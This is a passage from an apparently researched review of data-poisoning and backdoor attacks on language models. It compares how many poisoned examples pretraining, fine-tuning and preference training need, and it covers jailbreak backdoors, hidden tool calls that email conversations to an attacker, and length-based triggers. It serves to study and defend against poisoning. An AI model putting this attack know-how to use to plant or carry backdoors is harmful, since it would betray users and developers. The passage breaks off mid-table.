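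The payloads were also simple. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A payload that takes more skill might need more examples, and there is some evidence that it does.

*SilentCall* (2026) examined backdoors that make an AI agent issue a hidden tool call, an instruction to another piece of software. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and counts a backdoor as installed if the attack succeeds at least 90 percent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Like the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, these results support the idea that the number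 of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They also show that a constant number need not be small. The evidence is narrower than that of Souly and colleagues, though, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

One pretraining experiment also suggests that a harder payload takes more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a shell command as the payload, using 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, yet the model produced the command on only 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, even when a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained it. But this was a single run, and the researchers measured success after clean post-training, which may have weakened the backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the low success rate was due to the harder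 payload.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026), which also concerns fine-tuning, presents the most direct challenge. It used poisoned examples to make the Gemma-3 model tend to mention a chosen subject, Catholicism. The attack was as potent with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40 percent.

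This contradicts any claim that the number of poisoned documents always decides the outcome, but not necessarily the results for backdoors. Clean answers that never mention Catholicism may teach the model not to bring it up, whereas clean text doesn't show the model what should follow a rare trigger. The experiments also used different models, attacks and measures of success, which could explain the difference instead. To find out, someone would have to test a rare trigger and a general tendency in the same setup.

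*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* also studies how the effects of poison change with its rate, but it covers how much corrupted training data worsens a model's predictions on clean text, not whether a backdoor works. Even if that overall damage depends on the poison rate, a model could still be vulnerable to a backdoor that needs only 250 documents.

### Medical misinformation without a trigger

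When the poison consists of false claims, clean text competes with it. A dataset with false articles about vaccines, for example, will usually also contain many accurate ones.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested this kind of attack using The Pile, a large public collection of training text that includes medical sources. The researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with AI-written vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content, according to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The researchers generated 150,000 such articles in a day.

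The attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor. Its 4.8 percent effect can't be compared directly with a model's collapse into nonsense, because the figures measure different things. Misinformation that needs no trigger can reach any patient who asks about vaccines, and it may also be hard to notice. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, reports that standard benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The researchers suggest checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as those between drugs and diseases.

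The result for 2,000 articles comes from a dataset of one size, so it doesn't show how many false articles it would take to poison a larger one. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of false articles fixed and adding more ordinary medical text. If accurate articles compete with false ones, the effect should shrink as more text is added. That would mean the constant number found for backdoors doesn't apply to misinformation, and that large datasets offer some protection against it.

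### A trigger and response that never appear in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither sequence appeared in the training data. A developer who learned the secret prompt therefore couldn't find the poison by searching the data for it, as they could with the trigger of an ordinary backdoor.

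Their method relies on the gradient, which is the direction in which training on a given text would adjust the model's parameters. The researchers took a model that was already trained and computed the gradient for the secret pair. They then searched for other texts with a similar gradient, scoring each candidate by

cos(∇*L*(secret), ∇*L*(poison)),

where *L* is the training loss and ∇*L* its gradient. The score is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. Training on a text with a high score moves the model in much the same direction as training on the secret pair would, without showing it the pair.

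The researchers added these texts to the training data for new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the poison below 0.005 percent of the tokens. To test the attack, they gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20. The largest model had so many of the correct tokens in its top 20 that the probability of this happening by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

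That is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something about the secret, but weaker evidence of a usable backdoor, because a token can be among the model's 20 most likely predictions without being the one it writes. Putting the secret pair directly into the data worked better than the indirect method. The indirect method seemed to work best on the largest model. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from each example, but that model also trained on twice as many tokens as the others.

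Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained a model on their data. An attacker would find it awkward because it takes a lot of computing power and assumes knowledge of the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens, although poison made with a model of one size did work on models of other sizes. The poisoned texts are also an obvious jumble of words. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so a developer's ordinary filtering would probably have removed them.

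## How many poisoned examples does supervised fine-tuning take?

In pretraining, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The same seems to hold for supervised fine-tuning, which takes fewer poisoned examples. Simple backdoors have mostly taken between 50 and 100 examples, few enough for one contractor to supply. Harder behaviours can take many more, and the number depends on training settings that an attacker usually doesn't control.

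### A hundred examples in 2023

The figure of 100 comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned T5, an older family of language models. The training data came from ten datasets that ask for a judgement about a text, such as whether a review is favourable or a comment is toxic. Each dataset supplied about 500 examples, and five of the datasets contained poisoned examples. The trigger was the name of a film character, and the poisoned examples paired negative texts containing the name with a positive label.

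To test the models, the researchers inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen datasets that were not part of the training. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2 percent of the training data, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8 percent of these texts as positive. Most of the experiments made the phrase positive, although the paper's abstract describes giving phrases a negative polarity. The one test that made the phrase negative had a success rate of 81 percent.

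A reviewer could catch these examples because their labels are plainly wrong, so Wan and colleagues also tried poison with correct labels. They used positive texts that mentioned the name often and that a language model tended to misread as negative. These were less effective than the mislabelled examples, even when four times as many were used. The success rate was 55.6 percent with 100 examples, 71.6 percent with 200 and 77.6 percent with 400.

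Their other attack aimed to ruin the model's output on any task when the name appeared. Its success depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples, as well as on the total number of those examples. The researchers kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. When all the poison was in two tasks, inserting the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. When it was spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

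None of these experiments varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so they can't show whether 100 poisoned examples would still be enough in a dataset 20 times as large.

### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They mixed the poisoned examples with ordinary instructions and with harmful requests without the trigger, which were answered with refusals. They always included as many of these refusals as poisoned examples, to teach the model to keep refusing when the trigger was absent.

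The full datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When the researchers scattered the poisoned examples at random, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many there were, and the hundredfold increase in data made little difference. The models still refused harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

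They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. The attack success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest. The evidence for the largest dataset is weaker because cost limited the researchers to one run for most of the poison counts they tested.

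They then used the formula-searching program from their pretraining analysis to describe the Llama results. It found

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−(0.86^*β*)),

where *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the total number of examples. The number 0.86 appears twice, with different roles. The first is a ceiling on the success rate. The second sets how quickly the rate approaches that ceiling, because 0.86^*β* shrinks toward zero as *β* grows, and *n* raised to a power near zero is close to 1 however large *n* is.

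| Poisoned examples (*β*) | Predicted success, *n* = 1,000 | Predicted success, *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 percent | 7 percent |
| 20 | 61 percent | 49 percent |
| 30 | 80 percent | 76 percent |
| 50 | 86 percent | 85 percent |

The amount of clean data therefore matters when there is very little poison, but makes almost no difference once there are 50 poisoned examples. On the curve, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000.

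The researchers warned that slightly different data could have produced a different pretraining formula, and the same caution applies here. The ceiling is not exact, since one of their Llama models, trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, complied with 96 percent of triggered requests.

Their curve for the GPT-3.5 language switch, (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*), has a similar problem. As printed, it reaches 80 percent at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the 50 to 90 that the actual runs needed. Rounding might explain the gap, since the 0.9 could stand for a value just under 0.95, which would give about 65 and 76 examples. Because the results depend so heavily on that number's second decimal place, the formula is useful for showing that clean data has a weak effect, but not for predicting exactly how many examples an attack needs.

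### Learning rate and order

The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. When Souly and colleagues reduced this multiplier from 16 to 1, with 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80 percent rose from 20 to 90. Llama models also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

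An attacker who supplies data to someone else's training run can't choose the learning rate and may not know it. A figure such as "50 examples" is a result for one set of training settings, and a model trained with a lower learning rate may be harder to poison.

The position of the poisoned examples in the training run also matters. Spreading them evenly worked best. Placing them all at the end was about as effective if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily, poison at the end had little effect because the last examples barely changed the model. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor.

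With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack worked when the poison came first but not when it came last. The clean training must have made the backdoor harder to learn without completely removing one that the model had already learned. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suggest that clean training somehow moves the model's parameters to a point from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn.

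When the poisoned examples came last, the amount of clean data did matter, which is an exception to the paper's main finding. The attack needed fewer poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. This may have little practical importance, because developers normally shuffle their training examples. But it could matter for a developer who fine-tunes a model on several datasets in turn, if the poisoned one comes last.

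### Are larger models easier to poison?

The Llama experiments used only one model size. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models did not get more clean data than smaller ones, so differences between models in the same family are easier to attribute to size.

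Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of poison, and only one had a trigger:

- In the first dataset, passages from books surrounded examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The aim was to weaken the model's refusals in general.
- The second mixed the same kind of book passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to give the model a political bias.
- The third contained coding tasks. The clean examples had secure code, but when the prompt gave a different year, the answer contained a security flaw. The year was the trigger.

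The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose from its level before fine-tuning. They then estimated the effect of model size with a regression that controlled for the poison rate and the model family. The coefficient on the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would add about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.09 to the score, respectively.

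The first two effects were statistically significant, but the effect for the code backdoor was not (p = 0.129). It became significant when the researchers excluded Gemma-2, a family whose larger models seemed less vulnerable than its smaller ones. A result that depends on excluding the one family that contradicts the trend is weak evidence for it, and the researchers call the backdoor evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". They also note that Gemma-2's smallest model may be unusually easy to poison.

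In the untriggered datasets, the poison only had to shift the model's general behaviour, and the book passages contained no competing answers to the same questions. In the triggered dataset, the clean and poisoned examples contained similar coding requests, so the model had to learn that a different year called for different code. Besides learning more from each example, larger models may also lose their safety training more easily, as the researchers suggest. That would help explain the results for harmful requests, but it has little bearing on how easily a model learns a new trigger.

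As Anwar and colleagues noted, Wan and colleagues got mixed results on model size, and their attacks all used triggers. When they taught models to treat a name as positive, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter model. But in their attack on arbitrary tasks, scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 points for the largest, with 11 billion parameters. The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is therefore fairly good for general changes in behaviour, but much less clear for backdoors.

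Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four of OpenAI's GPT models, and their results show that 100 poisoned examples are not always enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned a political bias that scored near the top of the scale, but most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor at any poison count up to 100. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, with 100 examples. The SilentCall experiments on hidden tool calls also took more than 100 examples, about 1,000.

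### Poison that contains only a word of agreement

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, showed that a poisoned SFT example doesn't have to contain the response the attacker wants. Each poisoned example was a harmful request followed by a one-word trigger, with only "Sure" as the response. The training data contained no harmful answers. It also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each answered with a refusal, as in the Llama experiments of Souly and colleagues.

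The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Once a dataset contained about 50 poisoned examples, the models started almost every response to a triggered request with "Sure", and gave a harmful answer in about 60 to 80 percent of cases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers without the trigger stayed below 15 percent. The threshold of about 50 examples was similar for both model sizes and all dataset sizes.

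GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" after about 50 poisoned examples, but it ended its response there and produced almost no harmful answers, even with more poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training separates agreeing to a request from carrying it out. This is plausible, but a comparison between two Llama models and one closed model can't establish it, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-3.5-turbo may instead have learned that the right response is one word long.

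The number of examples required depends on what counts as success. About 50 were enough to make all three models produce the word of agreement, but no number the researchers tried was enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo give the harmful answer.

They also removed the harmful requests from the training data, leaving only harmless prompts in the poisoned examples. The models then needed about 150 poisoned examples to say "Sure" reliably. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of requests with the trigger and about 5 percent without it. This backdoor is much weaker, but the poison would be harder to recognise because neither the prompts nor the responses contain anything harmful.

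A filter that looks for harmful responses would miss both versions. A reviewer might still notice dozens of unrelated prompts that all end in the same word and have the same one-word answer. Tan and colleagues recommend searching for this kind of pattern, but add that an attacker could make it less obvious by using several triggers.

### Input length as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, so even a search for repeated words would not find the trigger. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, need explicit information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". A model can therefore learn to behave differently once an input passes a certain length, whatever the text is about.

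In the main experiments, models classified texts, and the poison taught them to choose one particular category for inputs that met the length condition. With 90 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 91.4 percent, with a spread of 8.5 points. A model trained without the poison chose that category for about 25 percent of such inputs, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 91.4 percent. Success approached 100 percent when about 5 percent of the training data was poisoned.

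In the researchers' standard setup, which used 300 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded almost every time on models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This shows that models of very different sizes can learn the rule, but not whether larger ones need fewer examples, because 300 was enough for all of them.

To check that the models were responding to position, Wen and colleagues gave a poisoned model inputs too short to activate the backdoor and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. But when they tripled the spacing between the numbers, so that a short text covered a wider range of positions, the model chose the attacker's category every time.

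A given input length will often occur in clean data with a correct answer, unlike a rare phrase. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding correctly labeled examples that met the length condition. The effect depended on how narrow the condition was.

| Length condition | Success with 20 conflicting clean examples | Success with 100 conflicting clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.9 percent | 78.1 percent |
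| A range of lengths | 98.1 percent | 86.7 percent |
| Any length above a threshold | 98.0 percent | 94.9 percent |

These results support the explanation suggested for pretraining, that clean data dilutes poison only when it contradicts the planted rule. Here, 100 contradicting examples noticeably weakened the narrowest backdoor, but a developer can't easily use this defence without knowing the trigger.

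A long conversation can also activate a backdoor without anyone intending it. In another experiment, the payload was a tool call that would email the conversation to an attacker. The poisoned model made this call and included the right text in 75 percent of the 32 conversations of at least 700 tokens, compared with 1 percent of those under 500. The researchers call this a proof of concept because a real leak would also require software that carries out the call. The 90-example figure comes from the simpler sorting task and may not apply to this attack.

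### How often the model sees each example

These experiments also differ in how many times the model trained on the same data. Developers often make several passes over a fine-tuning dataset, and each pass repeats every poisoned example.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Passes | Total exposures to poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, name treated as positive | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 language switch | 50 to 90 | 1 | 50 to 90 |
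| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 | 5 | 125 to 500 |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama models | About 50 | 1 | About 50 |
| Wen and colleagues, sorting task | 90 | 3 | 270 |

The poison counts in the table look similar, but the number of times the model saw a poisoned example varies about twentyfold. Repeating one example ten times probably helps an attacker less than using ten different examples, but repetition clearly has some effect. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 21.4 percent after two passes and 92.8 percent after ten. If they had stopped after two passes, they might have concluded that 100 examples were too few.

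This suggests that training for fewer passes could be a simple defence. Stopping after two passes reduced accuracy on normal inputs by 4.5 percent. Wan and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, which lowered the attack's success rate to 29.9 percent but reduced accuracy by 8.0 percent. A developer doesn't normally know whether a dataset contains poison, so either defence would mean accepting a slightly worse model to guard against an attack that may never happen.

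## How much poisoned feedback does training on human preferences take?

Preference training seems to take more poison than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the best-known experiment, a backdoor appeared in the finished model only when the attacker controlled about 5 percent of the preference pairs, or roughly 2,100 of them, and the SFT data was also poisoned. Simple SFT backdoors have mostly taken 50 to 100 examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that only 0.5 percent is enough for DPO, but they assume an attacker who can use the victim's own model to pick the most effective pairs.

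### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a dishonest annotator wants a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains an odd phrase. The annotator writes a prompt with the phrase in it, sees one English and one French response, and marks the French one as better.

In RLHF this judgment goes to the reward model, which gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction about which response people prefer:

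P(*y*⁺ preferred to *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

If the reward model scores the English response 2 and the French one 0, it predicts a 12 percent chance that the annotator prefers French. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. It is 2.1 if the annotator picks French, compared with 0.13 if the annotator had honestly picked English. Pairs with a high loss change the reward model most, so enough poisoned pairs like this one should teach it to score French highly when the phrase is present.

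The language model never sees the annotator's pair. PPO trains it to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

where the language model π writes the response *y* itself. KL measures π's drift from the SFT model, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. If the language model writes French only once in 1,000 attempts and answers 200 prompts containing the phrase, there is an 82 percent chance that the poisoned reward model never gets any French to reward.

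DPO removes the sampling step with some algebra. The model that maximises the PPO objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Solving this for *r* and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss with no reward model in it:

−log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π_SFT(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π_SFT(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

Training on the annotator's pair now directly raises the probability of the French response relative to the English one. In principle, DPO and PPO are meant to produce the same final model, so any difference in their vulnerability comes from how each method trains the model.

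Because the loss depends on the relative probability of the two responses, it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the French one. For example, the loss falls if training halves the probability of the French response but cuts that of the English response to a tenth of what it was.

There is good evidence that a poisoned reward model does not always corrupt the language model. The evidence that DPO is easier to poison than PPO is much weaker.

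### Fooling the reward model, then the language model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger word and prefers the more harmful of two responses. They took about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had chosen the less harmful response. In a random subset, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels.

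They tested reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on new pairs that contained the trigger. The table shows how often the safer response got the higher score.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7-billion reward model | 13-billion reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 percent | 76.3 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 42.5 percent | 45.1 percent |
| 1 percent | 42.3 percent | 42.0 percent |
| 3 percent | 38.2 percent | 29.5 percent |
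| 4 percent | 30.4 percent | 31.4 percent |
| 5 percent | 28.2 percent | 28.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 27.2 percent | 28.4 percent |

The researchers conclude that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 pairs, is enough to break a reward model. But random scoring would give 50 percent accuracy, so the poisoned model's 42.5 percent with the trigger means it only slightly preferred harmful responses. Completely reversing the clean 7-billion-parameter model's judgments would give about 27 percent, which required poisoning 4 or 5 percent of the data. Without the trigger, all the poisoned models were about as accurate as the clean ones.

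The researchers then used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO. They gave each model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the responses with a clean reward model. For both sizes, the backdoor emerged when 5 percent of the feedback was poisoned and was stronger at 10 percent. The 5 percent threshold is a judgment about when the scores with and without the trigger clearly separated, so it doesn't correspond to a particular attack success rate.

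The reward model was almost as badly corrupted at a 4 percent poisoning rate as at 5 percent, yet only the 5 percent run produced a clear backdoor, so the PPO step seems to add some resistance. The experiment can't show why, because the researchers used the same prompts for reward modelling and PPO. A higher poisoning rate therefore meant more triggered prompts during PPO as well as larger differences between the scores of harmful and safe responses.

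Rando and Tramèr suggest two explanations. One is that the attacker can't choose or label the responses the language model writes during PPO. The other is that RLHF already has to handle a lot of disagreement among honest annotators, which may make it tolerant of false labels.

The researchers call the backdoor universal because the trigger worked on harmful prompts about topics the poisoned pairs did not cover. A narrower attack needed less poison. When they poisoned only conversations about murder, 3 percent was enough, but the backdoor had little effect on other topics.

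### Was RLHF really more robust than fine-tuning?

The 2024 belief that RLHF was harder to poison than instruction tuning rests on this experiment, which has two weaknesses as evidence for it.

Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned dataset in the supervised fine-tuning step before PPO, training the language models to copy the preferred responses, which in the poisoned pairs were the harmful ones. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. But their main results come from models that had already been trained on harmful responses with the trigger present before PPO began. Measuring how much each stage contributed requires varying the poison in each one separately, as Sanderson and colleagues did in 2026.

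The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is the more serious problem, because the attacks being compared had very different aims. Rando and Tramèr write that PPO is much more robust than supervised fine-tuning, based on the 5 percent poisoning rate in their own attack and the 100 or so examples that Wan and colleagues needed. But Wan and colleagues were trying to make a model treat a name as positive, while Rando and Tramèr were trying to make a chatbot comply with any harmful request.

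Rando and Tramèr also trained 7-billion-parameter models on the 5 and 10 percent poisoned datasets with SFT alone and gave them the same test. No universal backdoor appeared. So with the same data and the same goal, SFT was harder to poison than the full process with PPO, which is the opposite of what others concluded from the paper.

This doesn't show that SFT is generally more robust. Souly and colleagues later needed only about 50 poisoned SFT examples to plant a similar backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, they started from a finished assistant, and the refusals in their dataset may have made the rule easier to learn. So poisoned SFT data can plant a broad backdoor under some conditions, but there is very little evidence that RLHF is the more robust stage.

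### Does DPO take less poison?

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same Anthropic dataset to attack DPO, and compared two ways of choosing which pairs to poison. In one, they chose pairs at random. In the other, they trained a clean DPO model, found the pairs where it most strongly favoured the preferred response, and swapped the labels on those.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, after two and five passes over the data.

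| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Selected pairs, 2 passes | Selected pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 percent | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1 percent | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4 percent | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5 percent | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

With selected pairs and five passes over the data, 0.5 percent poison had about the same effect as 4 percent chosen at random. After two passes, 0.5 percent had hardly any effect. An ordinary annotator could not easily carry out this attack, because identifying the right pairs requires the whole dataset and a model close enough to the victim's. Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with those of Mistral and Gemma, the other two models tested, and the overlap between those two was only 22 percent in the top 0.5 percent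 of pairs.

Rando and Tramèr found that PPO needed at least 4 percent poisoned data, but they mostly poisoned pairs at random. Their figure and the 0.5 percent figure for DPO therefore differ in both the training method and how the attacker chose the pairs. With random pairs, DPO also needed about 4 to 5 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained one PPO model and one DPO model on the same data, with 10 percent of pairs poisoned at random. They found similar results and acknowledge that DPO was no more vulnerable to random poisoning.

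They still suspect that PPO's two steps protect it from carefully selected poison, because Rando and Tramèr gained little by poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. This is possible, but it needs a direct test of selected pairs on both methods.

A newer result is also evidence against the idea that DPO is easy to poison because it trains the language model directly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. A Pythia model gave the poisoned response a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5 percent of cases before training and 98.7 percent afterwards. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 1.3 to 99.6 percent. Yet the attack succeeded on only 30 percent of new prompts for Pythia and 7 percent for Qwen.

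Both models had learned the annotator's preference almost perfectly but still rarely wrote the response the attacker wanted. The researchers suggest this is because DPO rewards a relative preference, whereas SFT would directly maximise the probability of the poisoned response.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that models were easier to poison when β was low. This fits the formulas, since a low β lets the model move further from its starting point. Attacks without a trigger were far harder than attacks with one. Even with selected pairs, they required poisoning about 25 percent of the dataset, which had about the same effect as poisoning 50 percent at random. A likely reason, as in pretraining, is that the clean data contradict these attacks.

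### Does the model have to produce the behaviour first?

Researchers have tested the sampling problem in PPO only indirectly. The most useful evidence comes from *Best-of-Venom*, in which Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried, without using a trigger, to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably.

The study replaced PPO with a simpler method called Best-of-N. The language model writes 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring one. The study ran three rounds of this, using a language model with 11 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion.

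They tested six subjects, each in both tones and on two datasets. The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 cases, meaning that the desired mentions became more common over the rounds and eventually appeared in at least 10 percent of responses. Favourable mentions were much easier to plant. In 10 of the 12 favourable cases, the model eventually made them in response to at least 95 percent of prompts, even prompts unrelated to the subject.

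The attack always succeeded when the language model already made the desired mention in more than 5.3 percent of its samples before the first round. A threshold in this region is plausible because, at 5.3 percent, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of 32 responses contains the mention, so the reward model usually has such a response to select. At 0.5 percent, the chance is only 15 percent.

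But the SFT data in these experiments also contained poison. On the larger dataset, from Reddit, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the preference pairs and 5.1 percent of the SFT examples. They infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a clean language model that already made the mention often enough, but they didn't run that attack.

They also tested the reverse case, in which a clean reward model chooses among the poisoned language model's responses. It seldom picked responses with the planted mentions until most of the responses contained them. This suggests a fairly simple defence of getting the reward model's data and the SFT data from different sources.

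*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the better evidence on attacks through preference labels alone. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on clean SFT data and then swapped the labels on 5 percent of the preference pairs, choosing pairs in which the rejected response was much longer. After PPO, the model gave longer answers than a clean model to 73.1 percent of prompts. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 7.4 to 9.9 percent.

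Length is an easy target, since any model sometimes writes a longer answer than usual. The researchers also tried to make the model use exclamation marks, which were rare. Their frequency in responses rose from 1.7 percent in the clean model to 76.3 percent, so PPO can amplify a fairly uncommon behaviour without help from the SFT data. The 1.7 percent probably understates how often exclamation marks appeared during PPO, which samples more varied responses, because the researchers generally tested models by taking the most likely token at each step. An exclamation mark is also much more likely to appear by chance than a detailed answer to a harmful request.

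Wang and colleagues used PPO, and their attack still worked better when they chose the pairs carefully. When they instead swapped the labels on random pairs with a longer rejected response, the model's answers were longer in only 57.1 percent of cases, and more of them were harmful. PPO's two steps therefore don't protect against all selected poison, though they may still protect against particular attacks.

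### Larger models and higher doses

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of models. It poisoned the DPO stage of 22 open models, ranging from 500 million to 32 billion parameters, in two ways. *Content injection* poisoned 3 percent of the preference pairs to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, when a trigger appeared. *Alignment deterioration* poisoned 5 percent of the pairs to make the model worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, when a trigger appeared. The SFT data were clean.

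The researchers conclude that model size has a mixed effect. Their content injection results support this, but their alignment deterioration results look more consistent. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. For content injection, the figures show how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the subject than a clean model did. For alignment deterioration, they show how many points the poisoned model lost on a quality score.

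| Family and sizes (billions of parameters) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Llama-2, 7 and 13 | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |
| OLMo, 1 and 7 | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Qwen-1.5, 4 and 14 | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 and 32 | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
| Yi-1.5, 6 and 9 | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |

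The larger model lost more quality in all six model families. This may be partly because larger models give better answers to begin with. The losses were mainly in helpfulness and instruction-following, while honesty barely changed in most models.

To study the poison rate, the researchers varied it from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted a curve to the frequency of the planted mention. For Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and the subject Tesla, the curve is

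*f* = e^(143.37*r* − 7.41),

where *f* is the share of responses that mention Tesla and *r* is the poison rate, written as a fraction.

| Poison rate | Predicted share of responses with the mention |
|---|---|
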